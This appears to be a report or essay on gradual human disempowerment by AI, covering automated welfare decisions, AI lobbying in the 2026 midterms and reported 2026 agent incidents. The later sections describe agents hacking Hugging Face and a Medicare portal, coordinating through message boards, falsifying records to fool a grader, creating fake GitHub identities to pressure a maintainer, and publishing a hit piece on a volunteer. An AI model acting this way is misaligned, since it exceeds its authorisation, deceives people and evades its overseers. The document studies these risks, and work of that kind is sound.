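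An attempted fix can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens keep their standard of living but depend on the state for money, whereas the state used to depend on them. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, urges governments to legislate before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Early action makes sense if that incentive is going to weaken, but a successful token tax would also make governments rely on AI revenue, the condition the proposal is meant to guard against. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

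### Where the oil comparison fails

Oil-funded states are the nearest existing parallel. Political scientists call them rentier states because they depend on income from a resource instead of taxes on their citizens. According to the theory, people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

Oil wealth alone doesn't determine whether a country stays democratic. Norway already had parties, courts and a tax system when it discovered a major oil field in 1969, and it remained a democracy. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined the long-run histories of oil-producing countries and found no general tendency for resource income to make them less democratic, though other scholars dispute this. Like Norway, many of the countries that earn the most from AI would already have democratic institutions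 when the money arrives.

Oil revenue also replaces taxes, but even a very rich oil state needs officials, police and soldiers, some of whom it may recruit abroad. If AI could also do their jobs, the comparison with oil would understate the danger. The comparison may also overstate the danger, because a government can own an oil field, which nobody can move, whereas AI profits go to companies that may be based in another country. Governments without such companies would still need their own taxpayers, or might become dependent on foreign suppliers, whom their voters cannot remove.

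### Australia's automated debts

Citizens can lose the ability to contest decisions long before a government stops needing their taxes. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave annual totals. If the records disagreed and the person didn't supply payslips, the software spread the annual total evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

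A hypothetical case shows how averaging income can produce a false debt. A student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The student earned nothing while claiming, so was entitled to the full amount. But averaging assigns A$1,000 of income to every fortnight of the year, which implies an overpayment of A$450 (0.5 × A$900) for each fortnight on the benefit. Over 13 fortnights, the student appears to owe A$5,850.

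The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people under Robodebt. The government had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. Before Robodebt, staff did more to check mismatched records, including asking employers. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

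Robodebt used an averaging rule that people wrote, not one learned from data, and officials kept using it after warnings that it was unlawful. The case is therefore not evidence about behaviour that emerges from training, but it does show how slowly errors can be corrected. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept using the method. Because the tribunal did not publish such rulings, other recipients could not easily rely on them. The government stopped using averaging as sole proof in November 2019, the same month it conceded a test case.

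A learned system can be harder to challenge than Robodebt, whose mistake anyone with a calculator could expose. The Dutch tax authority selected childcare benefit claims for checking with a model trained on past cases, which treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked the selected claims received no explanation of the scores. Parents therefore had no formula to dispute. The model was only one cause of the scandal, and officials had also demanded that parents repay whole benefits because of minor errors.

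Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used for purposes such as surveillance and policing in countries from the United States to China. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies alike, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between types of government. One was a formal human check that failed because users did not comply with it. Another was responsibility divided among several agencies and suppliers, which lets each blame another, so spreading control among many bodies does not by itself protect citizens. Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation to study, so their comparison cannot show how common these failures are.

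### Appeals decided by software

An agency with too many appeals to handle may automate those as well. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people reviewing an AI system's decisions may need more AI to do it. Whether this makes appeals worse depends on who files them and which of the first system's mistakes the second repeats.

Automation could make public decisions easier to contest. Suppose a system wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people. Appealing to a human tribunal is slow, so only 200 people do it, and the tribunal corrects 80 per cent of those cases, or 160. A free and instant automated appeal might attract 600 people. It would then help more people than the tribunal if it corrected at least 27 per cent of their cases (160/600).

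A model that reviews appeals may repeat the original system's mistakes if it learned from the same past decisions. If 600 people appeal against wrong decisions and the model corrects only 10 per cent of them, 60 people get their benefits and 540 lose again. The agency could then report that 90 per cent of these appeals had confirmed its decisions, and a minister might quote that figure as evidence of accuracy. To find these errors, the agency would have to give a random sample of the rejected appeals to people who could re-examine the evidence and overturn the result.

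### Orders that people can refuse

Automation could also remove a check on rulers. Rulers depend on people to enforce laws and serve in police forces and armies, and those people can question, delay or refuse orders. In August 1991 a KGB special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. If machines had been able to carry out the assault, the coup's organisers would not have faced that refusal.

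Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 20 units, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The probability that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If automation cuts the number of human units needed from 20 to two, the probability rises to 81 per cent. Real units do not decide independently, because one unit's refusal can encourage others to refuse and its obedience can intimidate others into obeying. The example still shows that the number of people who must agree matters, as well as their courage.

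Human discretion can also undermine democracy. Officials sometimes obstruct lawful orders from elected governments, and soldiers have often overthrown them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that automated administration might reduce petty corruption and improve public services. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. But copies of one model would probably all make the same judgement, while soldiers judge at least partly for themselves, and whoever controlled the training could remove the refusal from every copy at once.

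A ruler could benefit from automating only part of the government's work. Replacing the analysts who know what a surveillance programme does, or the clerks who could leak an unlawful instruction, would leave fewer people able to warn the public. Automation would also weaken employees' influence within a company, because their objections matter only as long as the company needs their work.

### AI companies' political spending in 2026

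The 2026 US midterm elections partly test the idea that economic power turns into political power. People decided how to spend the AI industry's money, mostly on conventional campaigning, so the elections are evidence about the industry and not about AI replacing citizens.

Two rival networks did most of the spending through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. The other, Public First, wants stricter oversight. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026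 election* (Scripps News) reports that its affiliate Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its donations to a nonprofit associated with Public First could not pay for election work.

The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Two of the races Leading the Future entered were still undecided at the time.

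| Network | Spending | Congressional candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 17 | 10 |

Totals vary with what they include. Stan cites the writer Molly White's tracker, which shows $79 million of spending across 68 House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its high success rate does not show that its spending decided those races. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's committees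 spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, who lost in a heavily Republican state.

The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned advertisements about subjects such as immigration and the economy, and that some would not mention AI. A voter who saw one of these might support a candidate without realising that the sponsor's main interest was AI regulation.

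Influence after an election is harder to observe. Blocking a law is often easier than passing one, so a group may benefit from access to legislators, for example through lobbying, even if its favourites don't adopt its whole programme. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes a spike in lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of tighter regulation. In their filings for the quarter, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. These add up to $5.79 million, but POGO gave a total of $7.5 million, up 61 per cent from a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap between the two totals to different accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of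 any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

These sums are large for a single issue but not for American politics. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the same elections, and the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million. The two AI networks also opposed each other on regulation, which suggests the industry is not united, although both favour the technology.

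### Votes, courts and the people in charge

*Gradual Disempowerment* may overstate how much democracy depends on the state's economic need for its citizens. Courts, constitutions and habits of public service can protect people the state doesn't need. Pensioners rarely serve in the army and often receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet politicians seek their support because they vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, and that the remedies for disempowerment are therefore political.

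Robodebt partly supports this view. Most of its targets had little economic power, but a court case ended the practice, and the government elected in 2022 set up a royal commission to investigate it. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that both countries still depended on human work, and that pensioners have working children who care how the state treats them. Nobody has observed a democracy in which most adults were economically unnecessary, so these cases show only that courts and votes can protect a minority with little economic power, not that they would protect a whole population in that position.

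*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains how owners and officials can remain in charge of a system by law but find it difficult to switch off in practice. An agency may keep its legal authority and physical access to the system while losing the staff and skills needed to work without it. Switching the system off would then stop payments or hospital services. This dependence is not inevitable, because independent backups, trained staff and rehearsed transitions can limit the disruption.

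People may also lose influence while they still appear to take part. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will probably compete with teams that combine people with AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous systems. If such a team does well because its human members approve whatever the assistant produces, the team's output may no longer reflect those people's values, even though each decision is made in a person's name.

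Republican theorists such as Maas would object even if owners and officials fully controlled the systems, because citizens would still have no control over those owners and officials. This objection to gradual disempowerment is therefore about losing power to a small group of people rather than to machines.

### A scenario without organised opposition

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios treat technology as the main driver of social change and include too little about how people interpret it, organise against it or fight over it. In his reading, their feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

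The charge is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do name mechanisms, including competition between firms, the loss of wage taxes and the shift of burdens from one system to another. They also ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and answer that companies and states would use their growing power to weaken resistance. But they do not estimate how strong each pressure is or how much opposition would reverse it, so their argument describes a possible path without establishing its likelihood.

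The midterms produced the kind of opposing force that Jedlička finds missing. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. In October the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Joe Biden, who expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending.

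Yet the employees' protest also fits the argument it seems to contradict. OpenAI's president had a reason to listen because the company needs skilled people, who can leave. If AI did their jobs, a similar protest might achieve less. Opposition may therefore be most effective early, while opponents have more leverage, though neither side has tested this. Jedlička does not promise a good outcome either, since he thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

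### Trends that would support either side

To detect disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of the economy, AI's share as a separate category, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These figures would show whether institutions need people less, but critics could accept all of them and still deny that the political consequences follow. The table adds trends that are more directly relevant to this disagreement.

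| What to observe | Would support gradual disempowerment | Would support its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Public revenue | Rights and services shrink as wage taxes fall | Revenue comes from AI profits, but rights and services survive |
| Appeals against automated decisions | Agencies lose cases and carry on as before | Courts stop faulty systems quickly, and agencies comply |
| Dependence on suppliers | Agencies can no longer run a service without its AI system | Agencies switch systems off in regular tests and keep working |
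| Police and armed forces | A few people can direct forces that once needed thousands | Laws keep many people involved in any use of force |
| Public opposition | Strikes and lost votes stop changing policy | Governments change course after strikes and lost votes |

Comparing countries would be more informative than following a trend in one country, because democracy can decline for reasons unrelated to AI. If rights weakened mainly in democracies where labour's share of income had already fallen fast, the economic part of the argument would gain support. If rights held up just as well there for many years as in democracies where it had fallen slowly, the critics would have the better case. Governments could provide evidence on appeals much sooner by publishing how often a person overturns an automated decision and how long the agency takes to correct the same error for everyone else.

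## Agents that act without permission

Robodebt applied a rule that officials had chosen and could have dropped. An agent can also take steps that even its operators did not choose. In several well-documented cases in 2026, agents broke into computer systems or deceived people without permission. Nobody has shown that any of these agents sought a political result, so the incidents alone do not show that such agents would cause political harm.

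### How a goal leads to unauthorised steps

A person who gives an agent a goal rarely lists every step, so the agent chooses most of them itself. If its training rewarded only finishing the task, it has not learned to avoid steps that its operator would have forbidden.

Suppose an agent must complete a table of hospital spending, but an official has restricted some of the data. Completing the table earns 1 point. Permitted methods succeed with probability p, and an unauthorised step raises this to q. If trainers catch that step with probability d and deduct k points for it, the step pays when

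q − p > dk

With p at 0.05 and q at 0.4, the gain is 0.35. If trainers catch one such step in five, they must deduct more than 1.75 points (0.35/0.2) to outweigh the gain. If they look only at the finished table, k is zero and any gain is enough to make the step worthwhile. Rewarding honesty also helps. An agent that earned 0.5 points for reporting that it couldn't finish would do better to stop.

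Training strengthens whatever behaviour has scored well, so agents needn't make this calculation themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have contributed to the attack described below.

An agent's unauthorised steps can include influencing people, since they approve requests, review code and hold passwords. In the example, the official could release the data, so even an agent with no interest in politics might send that official a misleading or threatening message as the quickest way to complete the table. In a comment on a post from Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, a reader similarly suggests that a system trying very hard to finish a task may find it useful to influence whoever evaluates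 it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account on 26 August, the same day that three outside researchers published theirs, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their report drew on six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers work for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research and took no payment from OpenAI, though the company could remove confidential details.

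The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone. On 8 July, one stuck agent found a way to leave messages for the others. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 per cent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

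On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details that people had accidentally exposed online. The next day agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and they later copied a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

By then, many agents had already worked out the hidden codes in a way the test didn't allow. They expected the automated grader to check their method, so they looked for information about the grader. Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the grader in 97 cases, in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. But OpenAI's grader did not check the method, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026), concluded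 that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents acted without malice but still went beyond their instructions. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but over 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

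A few agents refused to take part, and some that took part still observed limits. The agent that had found the login details vetoed another agent's plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, or manipulating people into giving access. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did.

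Most of the deception the researchers found was aimed at software. In at least 96 transcripts, agents falsified records of their own commands as small tests of a way to fool the grader. Reasoning about how to deceive people was rare and weak. That finding is less certain than the message counts, because the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts. About 5 per cent of the agents involved ran on the same model, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

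### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about health data and public spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. When the portal denied the agent's request for information, the agent found a way around the restriction to files that were not public. The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

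OpenAI learned of the access in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a general inbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents. Anthropic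 told the same hearing that it knew of no such incidents on Australian government sites. Information Age's later article *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too.

Australian ministers could not explain or investigate what had happened on their own website until a foreign company chose to tell them. This was a gap in accountability, even though the agent only took statistics and did not try to change a decision.

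### False identities on GitHub

In late July, agents tried to manipulate people directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, had given seven models a hacking challenge in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs across the seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

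In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several false identities to pressure one of them. One fake account claimed to have checked the code and found no malware, and another thanked the first for its independent review, according to The Decoder. An AI swarm could create this kind of false consensus on a larger scale. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change.

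The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* explains that the agent had mistaken two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its research. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such unsanctioned conduct "genie behavior".

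One of the 10 runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 apparently acted without permission in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused, so the runs were not independent. AISI also cannot say how far the agent believed that the people it contacted were part of a fictional exercise.

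### The volunteer who rejected an agent's code

The case closest to political pressure happened outside the laboratory, in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting program matplotlib, rejected a minor improvement proposed by an account called crabby-rathbun. Willison (2026), a blogger and programmer, wrote that the account appeared to be an AI agent, and that it responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

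The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In a post by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator calls the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator had switched it between models from several companies, so no single company could see all of its activity, and kept it running for six days after the attack appeared. The operator's account is hard to check, so there is some doubt about how far the agent chose the attack itself.

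The technology site Ars Technica added another false record when it published an article about the dispute containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It later admitted that AI had fabricated them. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the article's writers asked a chatbot for quotations from his blog, which blocks AI agents, and that the chatbot made some up when it couldn't read the page.

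A software maintainer has little political power, but electoral officers and planning officials also reject applications. An agent that publicly attacked everyone who refused it could make some of these officials reluctant to refuse, even if nobody had asked it to intimidate anyone.

### Could better tests have prevented this?

Much of the conduct in July depended on how people had designed the tests. OpenAI and AISI both switched off safeguards that normally protect the public, to measure the models' full abilities. Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible to solve as instructed. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and did not tell its agents to avoid social engineering. In some runs, it also mistakenly suggested to the agent that the challenge could not be solved within its limits. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make agents more than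 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

That is strong evidence against using these runs to predict ordinary use, but it does not explain every case. Some of AISI's agents exceeded their limits even when they had the information they needed to solve the challenge. The Medicare agent was looking up public spending, and the agent that attacked Shambaugh was working for a private individual. Even if normal safeguards cut the failure rate from one run in ten to one in a thousand, 100,000 runs would still produce about 100 cases.

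Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators wondered whether earlier disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic were a stunt to advertise powerful products. The Decoder points out that this charge is harder to make against a government institute. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so OpenAI did not control when the story came out.

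### Four further premises

The incidents establish that agents can act without authorisation, deceive outsiders and coordinate with one another. An agent that caused political harm on its own initiative would also have to satisfy four further premises:

1. It has a goal that lasts long enough for politics to matter.
2. Political influence would help it reach that goal.
3. It can reach voters or officials.
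4. It has time to affect them before anyone stops it.

Most of the agents in these incidents would probably fail the first, because their runs ended after hours or days and their aims were tied to a test. One agent that had organised much of the work on the message board seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face when it found no connection to its own task. Activity fell sharply after many agents stopped running on 12 July.

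But an aim can outlast the agent that first had it. The agent that set up the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the affected system in early July, and agents created a new one within about a day of the tests restarting. The new board could simply mean that similar agents respond to the same obstacle in the same way. Either way, the project may continue after an operator stops individual agents.

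### Why an agent might want political influence

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that very different goals can lead to the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. He called this instrumental convergence. Governments control funding, permits and access to data, and they can order a company to shut down a system. An agent might therefore benefit from influencing governments, whatever its long-term goal.

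The Hugging Face attack partly supports the first step of this argument. Of the 100 agents whose reasoning the model classified, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login details. They were gathering resources that might be useful later, although only for passing a test.

For most tasks, seeking political power would not be worthwhile. In the hospital example, a campaign for a new law on open data would take months, so q would barely exceed p before the deadline, and it would attract attention, so d would rise. A message to the official in charge would be faster and take less effort. Agents with short tasks are therefore more likely to pressure one person over one decision than to seek power in general. This limits the danger but doesn't remove it, because some officials make decisions that affect many people.

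The cost comparison also assumes that agents choose efficient methods. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents joined the effort to break into Hugging Face with no clear idea how it would help them, hoping to find something interesting. An agent could seek political influence for equally poor reasons.

### Reaching officials and escaping notice

Agents can already contact public officials, most of whom have published email addresses. The agents in these incidents opened accounts, published a blog post and wrote to strangers, and AI systems can be more persuasive in writing than skilled people. Contact does not guarantee influence, though. The GitHub maintainer rejected the code, and Shambaugh did not reverse his refusal of the change. Laws and election results also depend on many people, so an agent would have to sway more than one of them or find a decision that one official controls.

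The last premise depends on how quickly someone notices. The table shows how long the organisations running the agents took.

| Incident | Unauthorised activity began | Organisation noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June | August | About two months |
| Hugging Face | 10 July | 19 July | Nine days |
| GitHub | 25 July | 28 July | Three days |

OpenAI's delay looks longer if counted from the first warning in late May, when a team there saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. This claim comes from a test run after OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitoring.

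Political influence may be harder to hide than a break-in, because it only works if people see or hear something. Shambaugh knew about the attack on him as soon as the agent posted the link. But people can notice a message without realising that an agent wrote it or that nobody authorised it. If the message is a false story about a candidate and the election is two days away, even a three-day delay in finding this out could be too long.

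### When a campaign supplies the goal

The four premises are hardest to satisfy together if the agent must develop its political aim by itself, but a person can supply most of them. Suppose a campaign asks an agent to increase support for a candidate over six months and gives it accounts for contacting voters. The campaign has provided a lasting goal, a reason to seek political influence and access to an audience. The agent only needs to choose a forbidden method, such as creating fake supporters to vouch for the candidate, as the Mythos 5 agent did for its code.

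This failure would be less dramatic than an agent seeking power for itself, and it requires fewer untested assumptions. The campaign manager might have forbidden the agent to use false identities and learned that it had used them only when a journalist called. No published incident of this kind exists, and a campaign agent with normal safeguards and few tools would be less likely to cause one. The risk would increase if campaigns gave agents more freedom and judged them only by the support they gained.

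## What elections and surveys show so far

Feeds, chatbots and synthetic media reach far more people than autonomous agents do, so any national harm they cause should be easier to detect in election results and national surveys. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are a good case to study because campaigns, voters and foreign governments all used AI.

### AI advertisements in the midterms

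The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains how researchers at Wesleyan University counted political ads made or altered with AI. They followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and checked footage that looked artificial. They think their count is too low, because AI is often hard to detect and no federal rule requires a disclaimer. NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* give the group's later figures.

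| Date of count | Advertisements found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October | 220 | More than $137 million |
| Last weekend before the vote | Nearly 300 | More than $187 million |

For the 2024 elections, the group had found only about $50,000 of such spending. Greater press interest may have helped it find more advertisements in 2026, but could hardly explain a 3,700-fold increase. Even so, the AI advertisements found by early September accounted for less than 3 per cent of spending on all political advertising, which had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026).

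KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* reports that more than 90 per cent of the AI spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In Michigan, one video showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". In Texas, another showed the Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won. CNA reports that Democrats won in a landslide, as many polls had predicted, and that there was no major disruption of the vote.

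People decided what these videos would show and paid to broadcast them. Even a successful video would therefore be a case of misuse, not evidence that AI systems damage elections when nobody intends them to.

### Why a defeat doesn't prove that an advertisement failed

An advertisement's effect is the difference between the candidate's result and the result the same candidate would have had without it. Nobody can observe the second result. If a candidate loses with 47 per cent of the vote, the advertisement might have raised that share from 45 per cent or lowered it from 48.

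Comparing candidates who used AI with those who didn't is also misleading. Most who used it were Republicans in a year when voters turned against Republicans, and a campaign that is already losing may be more willing to risk a shocking video. Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, won the Republican primary after also benefiting from an AI advertisement that showed his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Results alone would suggest that AI advertisements worked in the primary and failed in November.

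There are also too few races to reveal a modest effect. Suppose AI advertisements raise a candidate's vote share by half a percentage point, and influences that researchers can't measure make results vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Researchers would need about 1,570 races with AI advertisements and another 1,570 without them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, but the House of Representatives has only 435 seats.

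Political strategists told KPBS that the advertisements had little effect on voters, partly because many showed absurd scenes. This is plausible, but none of them had measured the effect. UA.News' *US identifies 220 AI-assisted political ads* (2026) mentions research at New York University suggesting that such advertisements are better at mobilising supporters and raising money than at changing votes. Money raised with a video in one state might pay for a campaign in another, so the video's effect might not appear where it ran.

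Researchers could learn more from an experiment that randomly assigns television markets to receive an AI advertisement, the same message with real footage, or neither. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of using AI from the effect of the message.

### How many voters asked a chatbot

Voters' use of chatbots is more relevant to unintended harm, because the companies that supply the chatbots generally don't mean to influence votes. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that about half of US adults use chatbots, but only 8 per cent said they were using them for information about the 2026 elections. Most of that 8 per cent wanted information about candidates or issues.

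Other surveys produced higher figures, largely because they asked different questions:

- In May, 15 per cent of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026).
- A survey for a political consultants' foundation found that one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race, and that about twice as many had already received election details in an AI search summary, as The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) reports.
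- Two in five Americans told the National Conference on Citizenship, a nonpartisan organisation, that they had used AI tools to search for election information, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*.

People don't always do what they plan, which may explain part of the gap between the first two surveys and Pew's. Search engines probably explain more of it. Someone who looks up a polling station may read an AI summary at the top of the page without thinking of it as using a chatbot. The 8 per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate of deliberate use but too low for all contact with AI election information. However, a two-line summary probably has less influence than the conversations of several minutes tested in the persuasion experiments.

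Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined questions people asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, as well as ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that between 5 and 18 per cent of the queries were political. People asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than for advice on how to vote. Because these are shares of queries, a few enthusiasts could have asked many of the political ones, and users who donate their conversations may not be typical.

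Chatbots mattered even less after voting ended. Only 1 per cent of Americans named them as their main source for the midterm results, compared with 29 per cent who named television, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026).

### How accurate the answers were

A chatbot can harm voters by giving them the wrong deadline, even if it doesn't change their opinions. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton University, asked chatbots and AI search summaries who was eligible to vote and when, where and how to do it. Bode and Groome put the accuracy of most answers at about 92 to 95 per cent.

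Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, got worse results from seven popular AI services. In October, 13.9 per cent of their answers about voting procedures were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained an error that could lead someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had sent some of their questions through a programming interface. The researchers said they had compared the interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

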